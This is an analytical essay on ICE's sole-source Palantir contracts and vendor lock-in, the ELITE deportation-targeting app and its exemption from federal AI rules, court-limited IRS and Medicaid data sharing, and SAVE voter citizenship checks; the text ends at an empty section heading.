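In 2014 ICE chose Palantir to supply its Investigative Case Management system, which agents use to run investigations and link people, vehicles and businesses. According to contract papers that ICE (2019) released to the privacy group EPIC, the agency bought a perpetual licence to Palantir's Gotham software for 10,000 users, with ten months of support and updates. ICE could keep using the software indefinitely but still needed someone to maintain it.

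The system reached full operation in August 2017. Two years later ICE proposed to give Palantir a 42-month support order worth $49.9 million without considering other companies. Its argument, in ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019), ran like this:

1. The system is a version of Gotham that Palantir configured for ICE's investigators.
2. Whoever maintains the system needs Gotham's source code.
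3. Palantir does not let resellers or partners use that code.
4. Palantir is therefore "the only source, without exception".

This is the lock-in argument in ICE's own words, and its logic is hard to fault. ICE had asked in May 2019 which companies could support the system. Four replied, but none could qualify because Palantir would not share the code. Once ICE had built the system on Gotham, only Palantir could win the later contract.

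ICE compared the cost of keeping the system with the cost of buying another product or building its own, and concluded that keeping it was cheapest for the next three years. It also cited the "considerable sum" it had already spent, which was a poor reason to keep the system because ICE could not recover the money either way. A better reason was that the system worked and was only two years old.

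ICE did not depend entirely on Palantir. It had held separate competitions for data warehousing and for connections to outside systems, and it suggested that other companies might one day run the help desk. It also promised to keep looking for ways to remove barriers to competition. But in 2022 it signed another contract with Palantir, originally worth about $17 million, for the case system. ICE raised the contract's value five times before April 2025, once by $19 million, according to a WIRED report that Wancore reposted.

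The system's uses also grew. 404 Media published an internal Palantir page describing a "minor expansion" in 2024 to ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the agency's own employees and handles claims that staff abused detainees. The expansion put records of officials' conduct on the platform, though it may well have been minor as a purchase. An agency's leaders would want these records if they set out to control their staff.

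### The ImmigrationOS order

In April 2025 ICE added a new product, ImmigrationOS, to the 2022 contract at a cost of about $30 million. The software would help officials choose whom to arrest, track people who left the country without being deported, and manage each deportation from identification to removal. The addition brought the contract to at least $66 million, including the original $17 million and the earlier $19 million increase. That was nearly four times its starting value.

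The public found out afterwards, from a 248-character description that appeared in a federal spending database on 11 April and a five-page justification that ICE published six days later.

OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, an article on a federal contracting site, follows that justification closely. ICE argued that it urgently needed the software to carry out the president's orders on immigration and criminal gangs, and it wanted a prototype before 25 September. It also argued that only Palantir's software was compatible enough to be ready by then. Palantir already processed data from ICE and other agencies, and its platform had security approval, which can take a new product several months to get.

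The compatibility argument was probably true, but it gets stronger with every purchase, so an agency that accepts it once will find it even harder to reject the next time. The urgency argument has a different weakness, because the president's own orders created the urgency. If an order can make a need urgent, and urgency can excuse an agency from competitive bidding, then a president can largely determine the choice of supplier by signing an order.

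That spring, Palantir told its employees the project was a "prototype" and longer-term work was "TBD", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A year later the same branch of ICE, which handles deportations, had placed a much larger order. Voidly's *PALANTIR TECHNOLOGIES INC* (2026), a copy of a federal spending record, lists $86.3 million for modernising the branch's case-management system. The record does not mention ImmigrationOS, so the order may also cover other work.

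### A deadline that rivals could not meet

ICE made its most detailed argument for Palantir in a June 2025 notice that the agency expected to buy a new version of its investigative case system from the company without competition. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS to sole-source Investigative Case Management (ICM) system contract to Palantir* reproduces the notice.

This time ICE looked much harder for alternatives. It held an industry day in June 2023, asked companies for information in July 2024, received more than 50 responses and watched demonstrations of competing products. It wanted one platform for case management and data analysis, with a higher level of security certification than the old system. It needed the essential parts by September 2026. Palantir offered to deliver them in 10 months, while other companies needed at least 18 to 24.

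ICE published the notice about 15 months before September 2026, so the fastest rival would have finished roughly three months late. If ICE had chosen that rival soon after the information request of July 2024, even a 24-month project could have finished in time. ICE had dozens of responses to read and could hardly have chosen that quickly, but the rivals were disqualified largely because ICE itself had used up so much of the available time.

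ICE confirmed the plan in January 2026 in a notice titled *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) Investigative Case Management (ICM)*. In June it paid Palantir about $45.8 million for the modernisation. If work began only in June, a 10-month project would end in April 2027, seven months after the deadline that ruled out every other supplier. Palantir may have started earlier under its existing contract.

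### Moving the visa records

ICE next decided to put the Visa Security Program Tracking System, which a different supplier had maintained, on Palantir's software. The system holds the notes of analysts who vet visa applicants for possible links to terrorism or crime. According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, a company called Steampunk won the maintenance order in March 2021 in a competition reserved for small businesses. The order was worth up to $3.6 million.

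In April 2026 ICE planned to hold another such competition, for a five-year contract worth $5 million to $10 million. In the forecast, HigherGov's *VSPTS (Visa Security Program Tracking System)* (2026), ICE asks for experience with Java and PostgreSQL, which thousands of firms know how to use. In May ICE asked interested companies for information and gave them a week to reply, according to SamSearch's *RFI* (2026).

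On 7 October ICE cancelled the competition and announced, in a sole-source justification, that the system would move to Foundry. *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (Kimery, 2026) first reported this two days later. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) reports that the five-page justification gives no price, timetable or evaluation of why ICE chose Palantir. Steampunk received $1.65 million to keep the old system running for up to two years while ICE finds out which contractors can carry out the move.

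The sum is small, but this purchase shows more clearly than any other here how dependence can grow without a new public decision. In 2019 and 2025, ICE had at least argued that nobody else could do the work. In this case, several firms could have maintained the existing system, and ICE had already planned to let them compete. The visa applications, which used to send data to an analysis platform built by Palantir, will now run inside one.

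ICE is also moving records that are known to have flaws. *ICE and CBP Should Improve Visa Security Program Screening and Vetting Operations* (2022), an audit by the DHS inspector general, examined a random sample of 120 applications from the 179,177 that analysts had vetted by hand over three years. In 13 of them, the analysts' notes did not support their conclusions, although the auditors found no sign that the decisions were wrong. In two others, notes were lost in transfer to ICE's tracking system, once because they exceeded a character limit and once because of a programming flaw. If notes were missing at the same rate across all the vetted applications, about 3,000 files would be incomplete, but two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

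All three of the audit's recommendations were still open two days after ICE announced the move. The system may no longer lose notes, since ICE told the auditors that it had removed the limit in July 2022. The auditors kept that recommendation open pending proof that a redesigned interface worked. But Tang found nothing in the justification about checking that the records arrive intact. If they don't, officials will find it harder to tell whether Steampunk's system, the transfer or Foundry lost them.

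### Spending ceilings and money committed

Reports about Palantir's contracts often quote a ceiling, which is the most an agency may order. The money the agency has legally committed, called an obligation, can be far smaller.

| Agreement | Date | Ceiling | Money committed | How the agency chose Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, ImmigrationOS | April 2025 | – | About $30 million | Added to a 2022 contract |
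| IRS, whole agency | 22 September 2025 | Not in the notice | Not in the notice | Follow-on to an order that was open to competition |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whole department | 12 February 2026 | $1 billion over five years | $0 at signing | One offer |
| ICE, deportation case management, under the DHS agreement | 30 April 2026 | – | $86.3 million | Order under the DHS agreement |

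The US Army has a higher ceiling than any of these. In the summer of 2025, it announced an agreement that lets it order up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. The Army doesn't have to spend the full amount, and DHS likewise hadn't committed to any spending when it signed its agreement. ICE's order accounts for about 9% of the DHS ceiling.

A ceiling still matters, because an agency can buy up to that amount without reconsidering who should supply it. The DHS agreement covers Palantir licences and services "department wide" until February 2031. On 14 May 2026, DHS posted its justification for limiting the purchase to Palantir, according to Govly's *DHS Blanket Purchase Agreement for Palantir Investigative Case Management System* (2026). By then the agreement was three months old and ICE had used it.

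The official record also makes the DHS agreement look more competitive than it was. In FPDS (2026), the federal contracts database, officials classed it as both "Full and Open Competition" and "Only One Source". Both labels can be correct, because Palantir sells through a government catalogue that is open to competing suppliers, and DHS considered only Palantir from that catalogue. But a count of competitive contracts based on the first label would include this billion-dollar agreement, which received only one offer.

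The IRS justified its agreement with Palantir on the grounds that companies had been able to compete for an earlier, much narrower order. Its *Limited Sources Justification (LSJ)* (2025) is named after one application, Lead Case Analysis, but covers everything in Palantir's government catalogue, for use across the agency and its criminal investigation branch.

Other departments have reasoned similarly. The U.S. Army's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023) cites "only one responsible source" for Palantir licences on the Maven system, and the State Department (2025) asked for approval to limit an agreement covering Foundry to one company. At U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles applications for citizenship and work permits, Palantir began with a contract for less than $100,000. Fortune (2025) reports that the contract paid for "Phase 0"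 of a platform for detecting marriage fraud. An agency can start such a project with very little scrutiny, and ICE's history suggests that the first contract may matter more than its low price would indicate.

### Agencies that left or tried to

ICE has already left Palantir once, when it retired FALCON, a Gotham platform that its investigators used for analysis, in late 2022. The investigators' branch also spent more than $150 million on its own analysis platform, RAVEn. In August 2026 the inspector general reported that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using RAVEn, and ICE has begun to shut it down. By the time of that report, the agency had asked for a single platform for case management and analysis and chosen Palantir to provide it.

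This is the best evidence that an agency can stop using a Palantir product, and also that stopping isn't enough. RAVEn failed, and Tang considers it sound engineering for ICE to consolidate on a platform that works. That is hard to dispute, but one failed project is weak evidence about whether another company's product would have done better.

The New York Police Department tried to leave Palantir in 2017. It had used the company's software since at least 2012 to connect arrest records, parking tickets and number-plate scans. The Brennan Center found purchase orders worth more than $2.5 million. The department built a replacement called Cobalt and planned to stop using Palantir within days, according to BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir*.

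The two sides then disagreed over the analysis that officers had produced with the software. The police wanted to move it to Cobalt, but Route Fifty's *NYPD struggles to move crime analysis from Palantir to home-grown system* (2017) reports that Palantir declined to provide the data in a format the new system could use. Palantir denied being uncooperative and called itself "an open platform", according to Complex (2017). These conflicting accounts don't prove that Palantir withheld anything.

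It does show where leaving gets difficult. Almost any system can read an arrest record, which is a row in a table, but an analyst's conclusion that two arrests belong to the same feud is a link inside the supplier's data model, and engineers have to translate it before a new system can use it. Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD’s Lack of Transparency* suggested a further motive, that Palantir wanted rights to the police data to improve the software it sold to other forces.

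Palantir responds to worries about lock-in by saying that customers can take their data with them. In a service description for British public buyers, Palantir (2024) promises that Foundry can export data to "virtually any system". Biometric Update reports that ICE's new data store will use open-source formats, which should help. DHS also insists on owning all its data and makes the supplier responsible for migration, but in ICE's notice that duty covers moving records from the old system into the new one. This is different from requiring Palantir to help a competitor move them out with the links, permissions and saved analysis intact.

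Governments can refuse a platform much more easily before anyone has loaded records into it. In April 2026 London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, moved to block a deal between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police, as Novara Media's *Sadiq Khan Moves to Block Met Police Deal With Palantir* (2026) reports. A spokesperson wouldn't discuss the deal but said the mayor would have concerns about giving public money to firms that act "contrary to London's values". Khan did not have to show that another product could replace a working system.

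Britain's national government is more deeply committed. Palantir holds more than £600 million of British public contracts, including £330 million with the National Health Service and £240 million with the Ministry of Defence. The Ministry of Defence's *UK5* notice of a follow-on award without competition describes software that works with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. If the ministry left Palantir, it would therefore have to consider its allies' purchases as well as its own.

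Public pressure can force a competition, but the existing supplier may still win. In August 2026, ICE withdrew a plan to give data-analysis work to a Thomson Reuters subsidiary without competitive bidding. *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA* (Smith, 2026) attributes the reversal to industry feedback, while Democracy Docket's *ICE backs off exclusive voter fraud contract with Thomson Reuters* points to a public outcry. ICE then opened the work to other bidders, and in September the subsidiary won a five-year agreement worth $125 million.

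### Who gains the leverage

Lock-in gives Palantir bargaining power over price. In 2019, ICE planned to ask for discounts from the company's catalogue rates, but it was about to publish a document explaining that no other company could do the job. Each new source of data strengthens Palantir's position, because a replacement platform would have to connect to it too. 404 Media's *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* reports that ICE is now buying LexisNexis records for use on the platform.

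Palantir needs the federal government as well. Its US government revenue rose 90% to $809 million in the June quarter of 2026. ICE's $86.3 million order, spread over a year, comes to less than 3% of that. Palantir could therefore survive losing ICE more easily than ICE could survive suddenly losing Palantir, but a quarrel with the president could endanger the rest of Palantir's US government revenue. DHS can also stop placing orders, because its agreement doesn't require it to place any.

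A supplier could restrain an executive by refusing some kinds of work. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of Levine's letter, Palantir turned down certain contracts in 2020 because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement", but its later work for ICE's deportation branch reverses that position. Such refusals are a weak check because the company can drop them when it likes. Palantir is also an intermediary between the government and other suppliers. The Pentagon gets access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mainly through Palantir, according to JBizNews' *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, so Palantir had an interest in the outcome when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over military use.

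For now, the executive and the supplier have little reason to fight, because officials want more capability quickly and Palantir wants to sell it. Congress, rival companies and the public lose the most leverage, because competitive bidding would have given them a chance to ask whether the government should buy the system at all.

Lock-in does not keep a particular president in office, because a successor would inherit the same contracts. It would tie that successor to the software without dictating how officials use it. A new president could cut off ICE's access to another department's records on the first day without shutting down the case system. Removing the platform would take much longer. In its market research, ICE received estimates of 18 to 24 months. If those are typical, a president who ordered a replacement on inauguration day would depend on Palantir for at least another year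 and a half, and perhaps until after the midterm elections.

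## Whether limits on use hold: immigration enforcement in the United States

The government could quickly cut off ICE's access to other departments' records, but in 2025 it widened that access. ICE began to receive addresses that people had given when they filed a tax return or signed up for health care. Laws, and later court orders, limited which addresses it could have. What happened next is a good test of whether such limits hold once agencies start sharing records.

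Deporting migrants doesn't by itself make a president harder to remove, because only citizens can vote in federal elections. But officials could use the same records and software against their critics, and a limit that fails to protect migrants may not protect other people.

### How ELITE turns records into raids

Palantir built the app ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) to help ICE's deportation officers find people. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a leaked user guide and an ICE officer, known in court records as JB, who testified under oath in Oregon in December 2025. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports on both.

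According to the guide, ELITE's addresses can come from the federal health department, the agency that handles citizenship applications, and a source called CLEAR. Thomson Reuters sells a data product of that name and has often worked for ICE, though the guide doesn't name the supplier. ICE also pays private investigators and bounty hunters to help check where people live.

Each person appears as a pin on a map. An officer who selects a pin sees the person's name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and address, along with the source of the address and a confidence score out of 100. The score depends on that source and how recent the address is. The guide gives 98.95 and 77.25 as examples.

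The score measures only how likely the address is to be correct. A man with a score of 98.95 almost certainly lives at the address shown on the map, but he may have a legal right to live in the country. Under the guide, officers are supposed to check this themselves and "confirm removability prior to action".

Officers can also draw a shape on the map and see everyone inside it. JB compared the app to Google Maps and said officers prefer dense areas, because a single pin with a 10% chance of being right isn't worth a trip. Another agent testified about verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. If the scores were true probabilities, a team would need to visit 80 houses with one 10% pin each to find eight people on average. It could find the same number in one stop at an apartment building with 16 pins at 50%. A daily target therefore pushes officers towards crowded buildings, especially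 when the data on single houses is poor.

On 30 October 2025, officers waited outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon, that one of them had called "target rich" in a group chat. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, which draws on the judge's opinion, the officers saw a man get into a white van, looked up its number plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving, broke the driver's window, and pulled out and arrested a 45-year-old woman, M-J-M-A. An officer photographed her with Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", and a second search returned somebody else.

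JB suggested that the team had used ELITE to generate leads for the raid. Testimony also established that the map shows people with an "immigration nexus", which can mean any past contact with the immigration authorities. Those people include citizens who originally arrived lawfully as immigrants. The judge highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", though nobody gave an error rate.

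The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they expected to find farm workers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, his injunction of February 2026 bars immigration officers in Oregon from arresting people without a warrant unless they first establish that the person is likely to escape before they can get one. ICE must also report on warrantless arrests every 30 days. The order does not restrict the use of ELITE's map, so officers may still use it to decide which building to watch.

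The Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes Palantir's own warning that the software is "not for mass prioritization of locations", but JB's testimony describes officers doing something very close to that. The warning is a weak limit because Palantir also provides the map and the drawing tool.

### What "not high-impact" switches off

DHS describes ELITE much more modestly. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the department's 2025 AI inventory, presents the app as a way to pull hard-to-read addresses out of criminal records. The entry dates its launch to 7 June 2025 and classes it as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact".

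M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum that sets rules for federal AI, defines a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that many law enforcement uses are high-impact, but their own officials can decide that a particular use does not meet the definition. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 active DHS uses that officials had exempted this way and 51 that they accepted as high-impact. The Biden administration's memorandum had allowed similar exemptions.

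The label carries real duties. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists them:

- testing before the system goes into use, and an assessment of its likely effects
- monitoring for harm, training for staff and a fail-safe
- a way for people to appeal, and for users to give feedback

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring a system into compliance with memorandum M-25-21 or safely stop using it. DHS exempted ELITE, so these requirements don't apply to it. If officers relying on an ELITE score break down a family's door because the address was wrong, M-25-21 gives the family no right to contest the score.

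DHS justifies the exemption by saying that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and that officers check them before acting. But in the same entry, DHS describes the outputs as "enriched leads" that officers use to coordinate operations. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, says the inventory "appears to significantly understate the scope and power" of the product.

DHS may still be right in a narrow sense. It says that ELITE's language models only extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. If the confidence score and the map are ordinary software, then extracting addresses is all the AI in ELITE does. In that case, the public learns very little about the app from the exemption, since the parts that help officers choose a neighbourhood were never reviewed. The "principal basis" test has a similar gap, because an official can truthfully say that an officer,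 not ELITE, decided to arrest someone, even if the officer was on that street only because of ELITE.

A high-impact label might not have changed much in practice. DHS did apply it to Mobile Fortify, which officers had used since May 2025. In January 2026 ICE still hadn't finished assessing the app's effects or set up an appeal process. DHS filled in most of the missing entries for its high-impact systems in July, three months after the deadline. ICE also moved its number-plate reader, which it had listed as operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted the entries on safeguards. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum requirements.

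### The missing assessment and the new recruits

The E-Government Act applies in addition to M-25-21. ICE never published the privacy impact assessment that the act requires for a system like ELITE, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief of staff to the deputy secretary of homeland security, said the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse.

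Loftus also reports that ICE gave ELITE to new officers before it had finished checking their backgrounds. The agency had rushed to add more than 12,000 employees. One deportation officer who joined in that period said ELITE was among the first apps new recruits received, and that some of the recruits "should've never been hired". Five ICE officials, each from a different part of the country, said officers without completed checks were still working in their areas.

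All five are anonymous, and neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus. Other evidence strongly supports the claim about hiring. According to a whistleblower complaint that The Journal reported in September, a supervisor of background checks at ICE warned in 2025 that the agency was making final job offers before it had taken fingerprints or verified identities. The claim about access to ELITE depends much more on the unnamed officers, though if it is false, ICE could easily refute it with a list of accounts and clearance dates.

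If they are right, the failure had little to do with the software. An agency can wait for a background check to clear before it opens an account, and ICE would have chosen not to.

Lawyers are unsure whether the data should have reached ELITE. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) found no public record of a matching agreement between ICE and the health department, and no sign that people on the map had a chance to correct their details. They also concede that ELITE may not count as a "matching program" under the statute. They have good reason to doubt it, because the statute's matching rules don't seem to cover deportation work.

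### Tax addresses

The IRS operates under a stricter confidentiality law than most agencies. Section 6103 of the tax code keeps returns confidential but allows the IRS to give a taxpayer's address to an agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must send a complete request, which includes the address it already has, the investigator responsible and the reason the information is relevant. These conditions make it hard to search tax records for suspects, because an investigator must already have a particular person and case in mind.

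In April 2025 the IRS and DHS signed an agreement to share data under this exception, and several IRS officials quit over it. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026), the IRS could verify only 47,289 of them, or 3.7%. In February 2026 the IRS admitted that for less than 5% of those (fewer than 2,400 people), it had supplied address details missing from ICE's request.

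By then a federal judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, had blocked the sharing. After the admission, she wrote that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" as an address and still received a real one, Thomson Reuters reported. She ruled on 26 February that the IRS had broken the privacy law in sharing tens of thousands of taxpayers' data, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). Her figure is far higher than the IRS's, presumably because she counted disclosures made on defective requests, even those that gave ICE no new address.

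Two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington look contradictory. On 24 February it refused to block the IRS-ICE agreement in a case brought by immigrant groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* says the judges read section 6103 as allowing the IRS to disclose addresses "upon receipt of a complete request". FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that on 8 September a panel of the same court unanimously upheld Kollar-Kotelly's block on the agreement, because the sharing "indisputably contravenes" the tax code.

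The rulings are consistent if the word "complete" is read strictly. In February the court ruled that the IRS may, in principle, share addresses with ICE. In September it examined how the IRS had done so and found that the agency had processed requests in bulk without reviewing each one. Public Citizen, which brought the unsuccessful case, notes that ICE could get data even if its request left out the address, the investigator or the reason.

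If an IRS employee spent ten minutes reviewing each of 1.28 million requests, the job would take about 213,000 hours, or more than 100 years of full-time work. With individual review, ICE could still have obtained addresses for people it was really investigating, but not for everyone on a list of that size. The conditions in section 6103 seem to be meant partly to prevent disclosure on that scale. Bramwell (2026), in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*, quotes a passage connecting the law to the abuses that Watergate exposed.

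The limit held, but only after ICE had received its matches in the summer of 2025. Judge Kollar-Kotelly blocked the sharing that November. The appeals judges wrote that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy". They warned officials that wilful violations carry civil and criminal penalties, but the Justice Department, which has defended the sharing in court, would decide whether to prosecute.

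### Medicaid records

In the case of health records, a court allowed some sharing but tried to limit it. More than 20 states sued over an agreement between ICE and CMS, the agency that runs Medicaid. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that CMS could give ICE basic details, such as home addresses and dates of birth, about immigrants without lawful status in those states, but not about anyone else.

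CMS broke the limit within weeks. According to MPR News' *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), a file it sent on 7 January covered millions of people, including some living in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Judge Chhabria warned in April that the government couldn't use the data if it couldn't be careful with it, and in late May he paused the sharing of data for immigration enforcement.

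In July the Justice Department admitted that CMS had mistakenly sent ICE the same file of millions again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it, but a wider search a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. Alberto Briseno, an ICE section chief, told the court that the new copy had not served any law enforcement purpose, but couldn't promise that ICE had found every version of the file.

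ICE had also sent the January data to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir says it purged the data on the government's instructions and never uses customers' data for its own purposes. When the states asked how officials had made sure of this, officials answered that someone had deleted the file from the chat. They also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete it.

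Palantir's security markings and audit logs could have tracked the file on its platform, but not in a chat window. This supports Palantir's argument that its products are safer than the alternatives, although its own customer and staff bypassed the platform. It isn't clear whether any of the January data entered ELITE. Fortune (2026) describes ELITE as drawing on Medicaid data, but the guide names only the health department.

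These mistakes look more careless than deliberate, but carelessness is enough to defeat a limit of this kind. Chhabria's order depended on CMS correctly sorting millions of people by immigration status before it sent any data. Meanwhile, the government was asking the judge to widen the permitted group, potentially to all immigrants without permanent status.

| Dispute | Latest known step | Result |
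|---|---|---|
| Tax data, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* | Appeals court ruling, 8 September 2026 | The block on sharing stays |
| Tax data, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | Appeals court ruling, 24 February 2026 | No block in this case |
| Tax data, separate case in the First Circuit | Government appeal | The government argues that the law obliges the IRS to share addresses |
| Medicaid data | Order to the parties, September 2026 | The states and the government must agree on what the injunction covers |
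| Arrests in Oregon | Government appeal, 6 April 2026 | The appeal was still pending in June |

The Medicaid order shows how hard it is to define whose data ICE may use. Chhabria was unsure how the injunction should apply to people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. That programme shields some people who came to the country as children from deportation without giving them permanent status.

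### From migrants to critics

ELITE already has many of the features an official would need to use it against critics. Officers can look people up by name or date of birth, up to 50 at a time. They can also filter the map by "Special Operations", which the guide defines as "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action". In its account, 404 Media doesn't explain how leaders choose those groups. During such operations, officers may need to turn off ELITE's normal safeguards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the guide.

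Critics who aren't citizens would be the easiest targets. Suppose officials look up 50 foreign students who spoke at a protest and find that three have broken the terms of their visas. As with other selective enforcement, the three would struggle to prove that officials had a political motive. Deporting them would not remove any voters, but it might well deter some of their classmates from joining the next protest.

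ICE can't deport citizens, so knowing their addresses gives it much less power over them. Some citizens are on the map anyway because ICE defines an immigration nexus so broadly. To target the rest, officials would need another legal pretext and probably other tools. An officer at a demonstration could photograph a stranger with Mobile Fortify, but it would identify only people whose photos are already in the system, and in Woodburn it did not give one consistent match.

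The evidence that officials have used ELITE to monitor protest is thin. Biometric Update writes that ICE's methods are expanding into the monitoring of protest, but its account of the Oregon case is about farm workers. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Domestic Terrorism’*, reports that Palantir researched ways to predict protests for the US Army before it agreed to build ICE's deportation platform, and asks whether the company's tools now target dissent. The Army research is not enough to establish that ICE uses the results.

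Social media monitoring comes closer to political speech, because a team reading posts to find people to deport would also read what those people and their friends think of the government. In October 2025 WIRED reported that ICE was approaching nearly 30 companies about a team that would watch social media around the clock, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The stated purpose was to gather intelligence for deportation raids, and the plan had not yet reached formal bidding.

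One ICE official told The Intercept (2026) that the agency could use AI tools from the company ZeroFox to find whistleblowers and critics of the administration. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, called this plausible and said managers might plant information and then watch where it leaked. Neither described an actual case, but fear of being identified could still keep some officials from calling a reporter.

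Record sharing may also be extending to political data. Internal documents show that ICE tried to share voter records from six states with Palantir, according to *ICE tried to share voter data with Palantir* (Turner, 2026). The attempt does not establish what ICE wanted the records for.

Palantir denies that it is building a master list of citizens. Even if that is true, the denial doesn't rule out searching for one person in the records ICE already holds. The Privacy Act bans files about protest, but its exception for law enforcement may apply, and the ban doesn't protect foreign students.

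Nobody has yet proved that any officer has searched ELITE for someone because of what that person said. The best proof would be an entry in the app's audit log, which ICE controls. The public learned how officers used ELITE in Woodburn largely because M-J-M-A went to court and the judge ordered the officers involved in her arrest to testify. A protester who never finds out about a search has no case in which to ask for such an order.

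## Whether joined records can affect elections: the SAVE citizenship database

There is better evidence about how joined records affect voters than about how they affect protesters, because a voter whom the government mistakes for a noncitizen usually gets a letter asking for proof of citizenship, while a protester may never learn that an officer looked them up. Elections also bear more directly on entrenchment, because voters use them to replace an executive.

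Most of the evidence comes from SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), the DHS system for checking citizenship and immigration status. Since 2025 it has linked separate agencies' records so that officials can search them together, which is also the basic job of commercial platforms like Palantir's.

### From benefit checks to voter checks

Congress created SAVE in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of non-citizens who applied for public benefits. An official normally looked up one person at a time, using a number issued by the immigration authorities. Most people born in the United States have no such number, so SAVE could not check them. No state could put its whole voter roll through the old system, but states did use it to check some voters. Florida's attempt to remove non-citizens from its rolls with SAVE reached a federal appeals court more than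 a decade ago.

On 25 March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials free access to a system for checking voters' citizenship, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) to open its databases for the same purpose. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new SAVE a week later. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan's opinion in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes the changes.

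| | Old SAVE | New SAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Immigration files at DHS and two other departments | The same files, plus SSA's master file |
| People covered | Mostly immigrants and naturalised citizens | Nearly everyone with a Social Security number |
| What the official enters | A number issued by DHS | A full Social Security number or its last four digits |
| Size of a search | One person | A whole list |

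To check a voter list, an election official uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. DHS sends it to SSA, which reports whether each voter's details match its records and adds a citizenship code. If the code indicates that the voter is a citizen, the check ends. If it suggests otherwise and a DHS number is available, SAVE also searches the immigration files, and staff review the result.

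Many SAVE responses are inconclusive. DHS's standard agreement directs election officials to ask for proof of citizenship after "any SAVE response other than that of U.S. citizen", so voters can be asked to prove their citizenship because the government's records are incomplete.

### How the federal government collects voter rolls

The Justice Department has also tried to get complete voter rolls from the states, and sued California for its list. The judge dismissed that suit, *United States v. Weber*. In a passage Sooknanan quotes, the judge wrote that Americans deserve to know how the government will use records "before they are collected".

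Through SAVE, the government can obtain much of the same information more quietly, because states upload it themselves. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeals decision in the same case, *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), DHS keeps a record for ten years whenever a person is checked. If a state supplies only the last four digits of a Social Security number, SSA sends DHS all nine, so DHS can end up with a fuller record of a voter than the state had.

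The spreadsheet has no column for party or voting history, so officials could not tell from a list of SAVE checks whom anyone supports. They could make a better guess from a complete voter roll in states where people register by party.

Knutson (2026) reports in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* that DHS has tried to make some disaster and anti-terrorism funding depend on states using SAVE. A state that relies on this money for flood repairs may not feel free to refuse, even though the government says using SAVE is voluntary.

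In March 2026 Trump signed a second order that goes further, telling DHS to compile a "Citizenship List" of voters in each state, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026). *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (Bomboy, 2026) adds that the Postal Service was to deliver mail ballots only to people on a federal list. In August the Supreme Court let the order proceed but did not approve any particular step, writing that "time will tell" whether steps taken under it are lawful. In September the Court blocked the Postal Service's rule on mail ballots.

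This second order matters more for entrenchment than SAVE does. A state that queries SAVE still decides what to do with the result, but if a federal list controlled the delivery of ballots, a president's subordinates could stop someone from voting by mail without any state having decided that the person was ineligible.

### What the checks found

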